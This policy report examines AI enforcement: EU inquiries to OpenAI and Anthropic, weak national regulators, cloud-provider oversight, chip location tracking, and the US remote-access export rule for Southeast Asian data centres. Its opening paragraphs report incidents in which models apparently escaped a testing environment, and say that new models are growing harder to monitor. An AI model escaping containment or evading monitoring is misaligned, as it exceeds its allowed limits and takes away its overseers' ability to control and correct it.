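By October the Commission had named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of its requests, as cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports. But its legal powers over the summer's incidents are uncertain. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. Many of the Act's duties begin when a provider puts a model on the EU market, and a company could argue that a model still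 in testing is not yet on the market. If a court agreed, the Commission's staff and test environments would be of little use in this case.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission followed up by asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone or ordered a model off the market under these powers by the start of December.

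National governments are further behind. They had until August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the Act. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on Politico, gives the position in November 2026:

| Position | Member states |
|---|---|
| Formally named an authority | 11 |
| Made a provisional choice that still needs formal approval | 10 |
| Named none | 6 (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary, Slovakia) |

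Even the 11 may not all have a working authority, because a government can name an office without giving it money or experts. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, warned in 2025 that "most member states are almost broke". According to PYMNTS's *EU Member States Face Funding Shortages to Enforce AI Act*, he added that they were losing AI specialists to companies that pay far more, although regulators need these specialists to understand what companies tell them.

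### Capacity or will?

A shortage of officials affects China and the EU differently. A Chinese provider has to wait for approval, so fewer services launch. In the EU a model normally stays on sale while officials investigate it, so more models run unchecked. China would therefore look stricter even if both regulators had the same staff and determination.

Enforcement is also harder for the EU than for China. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in the United States, whose government objects to European fines on American technology companies, while the Chinese regulator deals mostly with domestic companies.

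Some evidence suggests that the Commission is willing to act. According to etailment, it fined Google a total of €890 million in July 2026 under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. It opened its first investigations of Google under that law in March 2024, so if the fine came from those cases, they took more than two years. Four months without a fine under the AI Act is therefore weak evidence that the Commission is reluctant to act.

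The national delays in naming authorities seem to be at least partly due to slow administration, since the same governments have also been slow over something they want. The agency that runs a €30 billion programme for seven large AI computing centres extended a deadline in October to give member states more time for their part of the work. Hostility to regulation could also explain some of the delay in some countries, as naming an authority costs almost nothing.

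What the Commission does with the answers to its questions would be better evidence of whether it lacks will or capacity. If it found the answers inadequate and had a working test environment, but still did not evaluate the models, lack of will would be the likelier explanation. If it tried to evaluate the models and couldn't find enough engineers, the problem would be capacity. Budget records would also help, because they show whether an agency asked for staff and who refused. In the open letter that Uuk describes, several civil-society groups and researchers urge EU leaders both to follow the information requests with evaluations, market removal and fines, and to build the capacity to verify providers' declarations about themselves.

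Researchers would need to know how often Chinese officials inspect services after launch, and whether those officials would suspend a national champion's popular product for a breach that gets a small company closed down.

### States that can test but not order

Most governments have fewer legal powers over AI developers than the Commission has. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines laws, guidance, strategies and bills in 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU itself, Britain, Japan, Kenya, Chile and Singapore. Only 22 per cent of the provisions it identifies are in binding law.

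The figures for testing are lower still. Of 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI, six are binding, and only two of those, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's framework law, require developers to have their models tested. Ninety of the 136 let companies or agencies assess themselves. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on assessing risk require anyone to send the results to a named authority, so a company could discover a serious danger and have no duty to tell the government.

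Several countries have built skilled testing bodies without giving them power to act on the results. Eleven of the jurisdictions have an evaluation body, and only the EU's can enforce anything. Britain's AI Security Institute tests some of the world's most advanced models, but only those that companies choose to submit, and it cannot make a developer change one. Schwab and colleagues call this "a gap in authority rather than in capability". Their evidence is stronger on authority than on capability, because they read legal texts and did not measure whether the testing bodies have enough people or computers.

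Bans often include no way to detect violations. Schwab and colleagues found 39 absolute prohibitions, 27 of which specify no way to discover a breach. Many of them are in criminal codes or ethics charters, which depend on someone complaining.

Companies may comply even when a regulator has few formal powers. According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), Japan's 2025 AI law relies on guidance, information requests and publicity, with no penalties for private companies. Yet a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Prabhakar and colleagues score countries' policies as written and do not estimate how well countries enforce them.

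A small state can also act through an existing regulator. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates supervises financial companies, and in guidance it tells them to have outside experts review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. The central bank has no authority over a developer in California, but it can pressure the bank that buys the developer's product. This works only in sectors with a strong supervisor. If a company sells a chatbot's medical advice directly to patients, there may be no licensed buyer to pressure.

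### Cloud companies as the regulator's helpers

A government that lacks information and technical staff could require cloud companies to supply some of both. Egan and Heim made an early and detailed version of this proposal for the United States in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). The paper started from a gap in American export controls, which restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but not the rental of the same chips over the internet. American cloud companies had no duty to verify their customers' identities. Banks do have such a duty, and the term "know-your-customer" comes from banking.

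Their scheme has four parts. The government sets a computing threshold high enough to exempt ordinary customers from the checks. Cloud companies verify customers above the threshold, keep records, look for fraud and report those who match a high-risk profile. The Commerce Department builds up the staff to run the scheme. The government also persuades other countries to adopt similar rules. Egan and Heim see a great advantage over chip controls, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, while a government cannot recall a chip after export.

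The threshold would apply to the total number of operations a customer uses, which a cloud company can estimate from its bills. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice, or 1.4 × 10¹⁸ an hour. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would then equal about 70 million chip-hours, or 20,000 chips running for almost five months. If a customer divided that work equally among four cloud companies, each would see only 5,000 chips in use and a total well below the threshold. Egan and Heim therefore want the companies to cooperate with one another and with the government to prevent evasion.

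Their scheme covers the development of models and leaves the running of finished ones for later work. This seriously limits its use to a host state, because a dangerous chatbot can serve thousands of patients on a few machines without coming near such a threshold.

*Governing Through the Cloud*, which Heim and several colleagues published the next year, gives cloud companies a wider role:

| Role | What the cloud company does | What the regulator gains |
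|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects models and data from theft and attack | Less risk that criminals steal a dangerous model |
| Record keeper | Stores information on who uses how much computing | Evidence after an incident, and leads on unreported training |
| Verifier | Checks customers' identities and some of their claims | A second source besides the developer |
| Enforcer | Refuses or cuts off customers who break the rules | A fast way to stop a service |

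Heim and colleagues argue that regulators now depend too much on what AI companies report about themselves, and that companies have growing reasons to hide information. Officials could compare those reports with cloud companies' records. If a developer declared a small training run but its cloud company had billed it for 70 million chip-hours, officials would know to ask about the discrepancy.

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those that trained highly capable AI models. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have required cloud companies and their foreign resellers to collect customers' names, addresses and payment details, verify customers' identities, and certify every year that their checks worked. The department had not adopted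 the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The revocation removed the main legal basis for the reports on AI training, but it left in place a January 2021 order that also supported the duty to identify customers.

The American chip rule of November 2026 revives part of the idea through export controls by requiring operators to find out whether a large customer belongs to a restricted country.

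A scheme requiring cloud companies to keep records would help most where regulators lack information, as in Malaysia, whose trade ministry has lacked details of data-centre tenants. It would do little for a regulator without the legal power to punish companies that keep no records. Most governments have no large AI cloud on their territory, so they would depend on other states to share what cloud companies there find.

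### Objections to relying on cloud companies

Cloud companies would have to report their own paying customers, and they may also own shares in those customers. Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and rent computing to it, so either would lose rental income and some of the value of its investment by cutting it off. A regulator can fine cloud companies that fail to report, as bank supervisors fine banks, but it then needs auditors who understand cloud records well enough to notice what is missing.

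Cloud companies could also be too zealous in enforcing against competitors. Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop AI models themselves, and a duty to monitor customers would give them a reason to collect information about rivals. If nobody reviewed their decisions to cut off service, they could also use that power to harm those rivals. Heim and colleagues expect the effect on competition to be limited, because the scheme would cover only very large customers. But those customers are the most likely to compete with a cloud company's own models, so this answer is not fully convincing.

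Privacy is a smaller problem if cloud companies report only their customers' identities and how much computing each customer uses, which they already record for billing. Even these records can reveal a trade secret, such as when a developer began training its next model. Foreign governments may also avoid American cloud companies if they expect the US government to see the records.

The conflict with privacy is greater when a regulator wants to know what a model does, because the cloud company would have to look at the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hoped in 2024 that "confidential computing", which protects data even while a chip is processing it, might one day let developers prove that they had run a particular safety test without revealing anything else.

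Some of the largest developers own much of the computing they use. When Google or Meta trains a model in its own data centre, there is no independent company to report on it to the regulator. Heim and colleagues would extend the duties to such companies, so that a developer could not avoid them by calling its computing internal. Egan and Heim leave this possibility open and call for more research. But a company that keeps records on itself is still self-reporting, which is the weakness the scheme was meant to fix. A host state would therefore need its own inspectors, or evidence the company does not control, such as electricity readings and customs declarations for chips.

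## How far computing can be traced to a place, a user and a purpose

Officials can use customs declarations and electricity readings to estimate how many AI chips a building contains, but not to determine who uses them or what for. Officials who have established where chips are, who uses them or what they compute often know little about the other two.

Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* describes a hypothetical operator abroad that rents a server to an authorised customer and later lets somebody else use it. A location check wouldn't detect the change because the server hasn't moved. Knowing the user doesn't reveal the purpose either. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, cites a report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI for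 finance and science. A customer could train something quite different on the same chips under an identical rental contract.

For a public service, purpose is probably the easiest of the three to trace and place may be the hardest. French officials can find out what the medical chatbot does by asking it about doses on its website, but the website doesn't show which country the servers are in. The reverse is true of a large private training run, because the building is hard to miss but outsiders may not see the model until its developer releases it.

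Laws also differ in whether they depend on the place, the user or the purpose of computing. A ban on exporting chips to a country depends on place, and the American remote-access rule of November 2026 depends mainly on the user. A ban on dangerous medical advice depends on purpose, so knowing where every chip in the world is would do little to enforce it.

### Who holds the evidence

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it shows | Main source of error | Cost in privacy |
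|---|---|---|---|---|
| Import and serial-number records | Customs, chip maker, first buyer | Which chips entered the country | False declarations, and chips that have since left | Low, mostly trade secrets |
| Site inspection | Officials or the chip maker | Which chips are in the building that day | Chips can arrive or leave between visits | Low for users, higher for tenants |
| Satellite images | Anyone who buys them | Size of the building and its cooling equipment | The roof hides the machines | Very low |
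| Electricity use | Power utility | Scale, and whether machines are running | Unknown mix of equipment, and generators on the site | Low for a large site, higher for a home |
| Location checks on chips | Operator or chip maker | Rough location of each chip that reports | Chips that don't report | Moderate, since it reveals the operator's stock |
| Billing records | Cloud company | Who pays, and for how much computing | The payer may not be the user | Moderate |
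| Tenant identity | Landlord, company registries | Who rents the space | Hidden owners and subletting | Moderate |
| Workload records | Cloud company or tenant | What kind of work the chips do | Similar work can serve many purposes | High, if they include code and data |

Import records go out of date when chips leave the country. Malaysia's trade minister said some companies rented space in local data centres, imported GPUs and later re-exported them, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). His planned disclosure law would cover the number of imported GPUs, but he didn't say whether operators would also have to report models and serial numbers. Without those details, an inspector who counts 1,000 chips can't be sure they are the same 1,000 listed on the customs form.

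Trade records also miss a great deal. The non-profit C4ADS identified $13.4 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips on Southeast Asian trade routes between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. In a single American case, prosecutors accuse senior employees of the server maker Super Micro of smuggling about $2.5 billion worth of servers into China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026). The second figure is an allegation and counts whole servers, but these differences can't explain such a large gap.

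Inspection gives the most exact count, but it covers only the hardware present on one day. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in November 2026 that his company had studied Megaspeed's deployments of Nvidia GPUs and "counted every one". Even if the count was right, it couldn't show who had been renting the GPUs.

Satellite images can help officials work out which buildings to inspect. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates the power of large data centres partly from the cooling equipment visible on and around them. Images cannot show whether a building contains AI chips or ordinary servers, so Epoch combines them with permits and company statements.

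Only cloud companies and tenants have good records of users and purposes. *Cloudbusting* (Brackett, 2025) explains that a cloud company divides customers' work into small tasks and spreads them over many machines. An outsider who knew where every chip was would still not know which ones had run a particular medical chatbot on a given day. According to Tan, cloud companies generally say they don't monitor what customers run, partly for privacy, but they are technically able to.

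American law already lets intelligence agencies collect some information on foreigners abroad from American cloud companies. Tan therefore argues that shutting Chinese customers out of these clouds would deny them chips, but the United States might no longer be able to see what they are building.

An employee may be able to report where computing takes place, who uses it and for what purpose. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill to pay whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the fines resulting from their information on illegal chip exports. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that a credible tip would have to lead to an investigation within 60 days. Evidence can also come out by accident, as in October 2026, when an exposed monitoring tool linked 32 export-restricted Nvidia chips to the state-owned company China Telecom, a very small number compared with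 the quantities American prosecutors allege.

### What a 50-megawatt reading shows

Suppose a utility's meter shows that a data centre full of AI servers draws 50 megawatts. Nvidia's specifications give a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100 chips and about 14.3 for one with eight of the newer B200 chips. That is about 1.3 and 1.8 kilowatts per chip, including the server's other parts. Cooling the building adds perhaps a tenth at an efficient site, though servers often run below their maximum. A fair range, with cooling, is 1.3 to 2 kilowatts per accelerator (an AI chip with its share of the server), which gives

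50,000 kW ÷ 2 kW = 25,000 accelerators

50,000 kW ÷ 1.3 kW ≈ 38,000 accelerators

A site's power consumption sets a ceiling on how many accelerators it can run near full power. A 50-megawatt site, for example, cannot run 100,000 of these chips that way. Tom's Hardware argued in response to Malaysia's plan that it is "virtually impossible" to determine the number of accelerators from power consumption alone, which is true of an exact count. The range above also assumes that the site does nothing but AI. If half of the electricity goes to ordinary web servers, the number of accelerators falls by half. If customs records show which model the operator imported, the range becomes much narrower.

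The ceiling says less about computing power than it seems to:

| | All H100 | All B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Power per accelerator, with cooling | 1.3 kW | 2 kW |
| Accelerators at a 50 MW site | about 38,000 | 25,000 |
| Total Processing Performance of the site | about 600 million | about 900 million |
| Power used by a customer at the American threshold of 12 million | about 1 MW | about 0.7 MW |

The site with fewer chips has 50 per cent more computing power, because each B200 does more than twice the work of an H100. A customer large enough to need American authorisation would account for no more than 2 per cent of a site's metered consumption, and a hot afternoon could change that consumption by more. The meter therefore cannot show whether such a customer is there or who it is.

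Electricity data can still reveal large discrepancies. If an operator has imported 25,000 B200 chips and its meter shows 20 megawatts, at most about 10,000 of them are running at full power. The others may be idle, in boxes or abroad, so officials have a good reason to visit. But if 1,000 chips, worth tens of millions of dollars, had left the country, consumption would fall only from 50 to 48 megawatts, which nobody would notice.

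### Location checks on chips

A chip's location can be checked by timing. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Since signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond,

greatest possible distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in ms ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore receives a chip's answer after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. It could be in Singapore or in nearby parts of Malaysia or Indonesia. An answer from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer, provided the answer comes from that chip. The method can therefore rule out a distant country, but it can't reliably distinguish Singapore from neighbouring Johor.

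For over a year, people disagreed about whether such checks were ready for use. Bill Foster, a congressman and former physicist, said in 2025 that the technology was readily available, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reportedly tracks its own AI chips in a similar way, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for mandatory checks, says that working prototypes exist on H100 chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

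Foster later said that Nvidia representatives had told him privately that they could track chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). His account alone would be weak evidence, because he has nothing in writing and is a sponsor of the legislation, but Nvidia's product announcements have since made it much more believable.

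In December 2025, Nvidia announced monitoring software that customers could choose to install, and stressed that its GPUs contained no tracking hardware or kill switch. The finished product, Fleet Intelligence, runs on the customer's server and sends Nvidia readings such as power, temperature and errors. Nvidia says it cannot change anything on the server. The software also lets Nvidia confirm cryptographically that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration, but only for Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. H100 chips are monitored without this check, so their reports are less certain to be authentic.

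In November 2026 Nvidia began requiring Southeast Asian cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence software if they wanted official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware. On 30 November it extended the requirement to all "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI computing, outside the United States. These companies will have to use the software to confirm the identity and location of their chips during American government inspections. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia will also inspect sites after delivery, though it has announced no penalties for customers who fail to comply. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that Nvidia has not given a timetable or explained how it will verify locations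 in those inspections.

The figure of 100,000 is hard to interpret because, as Trading Center points out, Nvidia hasn't said how many GPUs the requirement should cover. The total also matters for enforcement. Smugglers have no reason to install the software, so most stolen or diverted chips won't report, and only someone with a list of the chips that should be reporting can tell which are missing.

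Congress may soon provide for such a list. A House committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that in early December congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill with minimal changes. Congress had not yet passed that bill. The text that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered to the House in June is therefore probably a fair guide to the final one. It gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad, which could be any of the following:

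- periodic audits or inventories at the site
- periodic statements by an American company, or another that the department considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for
- a timed location check of the kind described above
- another method that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

The department could thus carry out the Act without requiring any electronic location checks. The Act doesn't direct the department to require kill switches or physical changes to hardware, and it exempts chips inside the United States. It allows the department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and "current end-user", but doesn't define that term. If the end user is the company that runs the server, the record would not name the customers who rent the server.

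*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the version of the bill that the committee passed. Rehman admits to having no legal experience, but the main objections are easy to check against the text. The bill calls for "periodic" audits, but Rehman argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, as with nuclear inspections, so that nobody can clear the site first. The deadline for basic security mechanisms has doubled since 2025, from 180 days to a year. The register of chips is optional, although Rehman argues that it would help with current enforcement and any later treaty on AI.

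The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the work would take ten full-time staff and cost $12 million between 2026 and 2031. The staff would spend most of their time on regulations, licences and reports, so companies would presumably do nearly all of the checking. Foster plans a bill that would go further by requiring an advanced GPU to have a licence to operate, verified before it could connect. The supplier state could then stop a chip in another country from working, as well as trace it.

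### What happened when China banned Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners earn coins by running machines that compete to solve a mathematical puzzle. China's government announced a crackdown in May 2021, provinces closed mines over the following weeks, and in September central agencies banned new projects and ordered existing ones to wind down. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, estimated China's share of the world's mining power as follows:

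| Date | China's share |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75% |
| May 2021 | 44% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22% |
| January 2022 | 21% |

The share had therefore fallen a long way before the ban. The estimates come from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their work and share the rewards. Some pools gave the researchers the approximate locations of their members' internet addresses, but these pools had only a minority of the world's mining power, and an address can be misleading. The estimate of zero is almost certainly wrong, because miners could hardly have rebuilt a fifth of the world's capacity in a month. The Cambridge group suspected that many had stayed in China and hidden their locations.

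Hashrate Index, an industry data service, put China's share at about 14 per cent in late 2025. Its method differs from the one behind the 21 per cent estimate, so the apparent fall may not be real. On either estimate, a great deal of mining survived despite a clear ban, a powerful police force and state-owned electricity companies. Some local officials may have known about it and had surplus power to sell. If so, mining survived partly because they tolerated it, and not only because it was hard to trace.

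Detection can take a long time even where mining is not banned. The larger of the two Thai mines described earlier, with 1,900 machines, ran unnoticed for a year or more, and the utility reportedly lost 280 million baht in stolen electricity. If each machine drew 3.5 kilowatts, the mine needed about 6.7 megawatts. At 4 baht per kilowatt-hour, it would have taken about 14 months to use that much electricity, which is consistent with how long the mine ran. The same power could run over 5,000 H100 chips, nearly seven times the American threshold for remote access.

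Electricity theft also gives officials a clue they wouldn't get from an operator that pays its bills. Even when they notice the power or the heat, they may misjudge the purpose. In 2021 police near Birmingham, England, raided an industrial unit they believed was a cannabis farm, partly because a drone had detected a lot of heat. They found about 100 cryptocurrency-mining machines running on stolen electricity.

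Large AI clusters should be easier to find than cryptocurrency mines of the same size. Mining machines work independently, so an owner can spread 1,900 of them over many small sites at little cost. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly over very fast connections, so they are usually housed in one building or a few closely linked ones. A 50-megawatt site needs a substation, heavy cooling and chips from one of a few suppliers, so the utility, the builders and the chip maker all know about it.

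A small AI service has few of these features. A server with eight H100 chips uses about as much power as three mining machines, and it can run a trained model without connecting to a larger cluster. The service may even be harder to deal with than a mine, because an inspector cannot tell what the hardware is being used for by looking at it. Most Bitcoin machines can only mine, but the same eight GPUs could be running the medical chatbot, searching for new drugs or editing films.

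## Southeast Asian data centres under United States chip rules

The American chip rule of November 2026 restricts who may rent computing in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had few rules of their own about who used their data centres, so their actions in late 2026 are a fairly good test of how far a supplier state can change a host's behaviour.

### From selling chips to renting them

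The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Chinese companies could still buy them through subsidiaries elsewhere until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that route. From November 2023, exporters needed a licence even for chips going to a third country if they were "for an entity" that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Such entities are called restricted companies below, and nearly all the relevant ones are Chinese.

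In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips that absorbed the 2023 licence requirement for the most powerful ones. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the scheme, which left exporters unsure whether the 2023 requirement still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it did, because it was older than the abandoned scheme. The guidance allowed "bona fide" data centre operators to keep using the chips they already had until further notice. It did not mention rented computing.

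By then renting was a large business. The National Law Review (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had become regular top-ten importers of AI chips, far above their usual economic rank. Tan reports that the Chinese technology companies Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Tencent, another Chinese company, signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips. Many Chinese customers in the region have reserved computing for five to seven years. In May 2026, Tan called such rentals "perfectly legal" under American law.

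American officials had asked host governments mostly about smuggling. In March 2025 Malaysia's then trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said the United States wanted his country to monitor every shipment involving Nvidia chips, according to Malay Mail's *Malaysia to boost export controls following US scrutiny* (2025). He set up a task force, and in July 2025 Malaysia began to require permits for American AI chips leaving the country. The permits can help stop servers from being shipped to Shenzhen, but they don't prevent a company there from using servers in Malaysia over the internet.

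### How the November rule works

The rule has two main licence requirements. The first depends on the customer and applies to data centres everywhere outside the United States. A company needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the company has "knowledge" that the data centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million units of Total Processing Performance (TPP). The second depends on the destination and covers advanced chips sent to or within Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use.

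TPP is speed times bit length. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The National Law Review has done the same calculation for newer hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
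| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 Nvidia B200 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |

As chips improve, it takes fewer of them to reach the threshold, which is already low compared with the deals that prompted the rule. Tencent's 15,000 chips come to 540 million TPP, or 45 times the threshold. The 2,300 Blackwell chips that the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used in Indonesia would come to about 83 million TPP if they were B200s.

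An operator can't get under the threshold just by dividing a customer's work between two buildings. BIS adds together "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads and operate as one, even if their only link is digital. If a Chinese company rents 400 H100 chips in Johor and 400 in Jakarta from the same linked network, it has access to about 12.7 million TPP. BIS counts separate sites individually, and Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to keep customers from restricted countries apart from the rest. Separation would hinder a customer training one large model much more than one running many copies of a finished model.

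In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. BIS also expects a chip seller to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone from a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, BIS treats this as "a red flag that presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'", and the seller has to resolve the matter before shipping anything.

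This gives landlords who would rather not ask about their tenants a reason to do so, because a landlord who doesn't know can now miss out on the next delivery of chips. In colocation the tenant usually buys the hardware, but the seller still needs information about the data centre where it will be installed, so a landlord who never asks may also lose tenants.

BIS also had to cover chips that were already abroad. Its powers concern exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and a rental is ordinarily none of these. The rule therefore counts a change "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" as a transfer. Suppose an operator in Johor has 5,000 H100 chips that serve Malaysian banks. One bank cancels, and a Chinese start-up rents 1,000 of the chips. The operator has then made a transfer that needs an American licence, even though the chips have not moved. The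 duty falls on whoever possesses the hardware, even if somebody else imported it. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), data centres abroad that American companies run are exempt from the five-country requirement but not from this part of the rule.

The customer test doesn't apply if restricted companies use the data centre only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, and the exporter reports this to BIS. The exemption could help TikTok, whose planned data centres make up a large part of Thailand's approved investment, but only for systems that choose videos. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) points out that the exemption excludes anything that generates text, images, audio, video or software.

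The rule also does not cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips were never exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Virginia that it can no longer freely rent in Johor. Tan thinks Chinese companies have probably preferred other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily on its own soil.

The 90-day licence window for operators that already served restricted companies closes on 17 February 2027. This part of the rule is poorly drafted. It applies to data centres that provide a "significant" volume of computing, but BIS doesn't define "significant". A&O Shearman expects it to include anything above 12 million TPP. According to WilmerHale, the rule also doesn't identify the prohibition that such a licence would exempt the operator from.

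BIS will decide applications for the five countries case by case. National Law Review reports that BIS will consider how effective the country's export controls are and how well its government coordinates with BIS on enforcement. These criteria give host governments a reason to be strict, which Nvidia's uniform halt to shipments did not. The United Arab Emirates has already obtained better terms. It also needs licences, but BIS presumes approval, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports an exception for transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities. No one can tell whether BIS will treat countries such as Singapore and Thailand differently until it has decided some applications.

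### Were the rentals illegal all along?

BIS claims that the 2023 requirement already covered many rentals, because chips could be "for" a Chinese company even if a Malaysian firm bought and kept them. According to BIS's preamble to the rule, which Holland & Knight quote, the requirement also applied when a restricted company was the buyer behind the transaction or the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than 50 per cent of the data centre's computing. BIS tells companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

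The 50 per cent test and the new threshold cover different cases. Suppose that each of these data centres rents chips to one Chinese company:

| H100 chips in the data centre | Rented to the Chinese company | Share | TPP rented | Covered since 2023, if BIS is right? | Covered by the new customer test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 9.5 million | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 40% | 63 million | No | Yes |

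Lawyers have several reasons to doubt the claim about the past. BIS had earlier advised that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to" its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale describes this advice as widely cited. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access to controlled technology, and it would have had less reason to do so if it already had that power. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes the bill as an expansion of the agency's authority. The House of Representatives has passed the bill, but it has not become law.

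The regulation's wording also gives the lawyers some support. It gives the example of an "entity" that is a cloud or data server provider located outside China but headquartered there. Such a company would have the chips in its own building, so the example fits an ordinary buyer better than a remote customer. But an example doesn't limit a rule, and BIS can reply that "for" is broader than "to".

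BIS's better reply is that its earlier advice was about the service, while the 2023 requirement was about the shipment of chips to the data centre. An exporter that sold 5,000 chips for a building designed to serve one Chinese company could have broken the requirement on the day of the sale, even if the later rental was not an export. Tan also writes that BIS could have restricted rentals by attaching conditions to chip exports, but had not done so. On this reading, BIS seems to have a reasonable case where somebody built a data centre for a Chinese customer, but a much weaker one where an operator bought chips for general use and found Chinese customers a year later.

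Nvidia may have seen the risk. According to The Straits Times, it was already requiring its cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49 per cent of their services before the rule came out. A limit just below half closely fits BIS's reading, but Nvidia could also have chosen it for political reasons or because it had heard what BIS was planning.

If the lawyers are right, most of the rentals before November 2026 were lawful everywhere. If BIS is right, many breached American law, and the United States failed to enforce its own rules. Newspapers had reported some of the deals, so American officials almost certainly knew about them. The United States, as the supplier state, would have been tolerating the rentals if, as Tan suggests is possible, it left the gap open on purpose because the gap let American agencies observe Chinese companies, preserved sales and kept a threat in reserve.

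Malaysia had no law against renting chips to Chinese companies, so it was not tolerating a breach of its own law in either case. It would have tolerated a breach only if chips had left the country without the permit it has required since July 2025, and officials had known and done nothing.

### What happened to suppliers, tenants and lenders

Much of the economic damage came before any official penalty. Press reports in early November linked the cloud company Megaspeed to a scandal, and investors in Malaysia then tried to work out which landlords depended on it. YTL Power, whose parent is one of Nvidia's cloud partners, lost an eighth of its market value, or 5.5 billion ringgit, in the week that began on 10 November, according to The Straits Times. The United States had not yet issued its rule or blacklisted Megaspeed. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it takes its duties under American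 export law extremely seriously.

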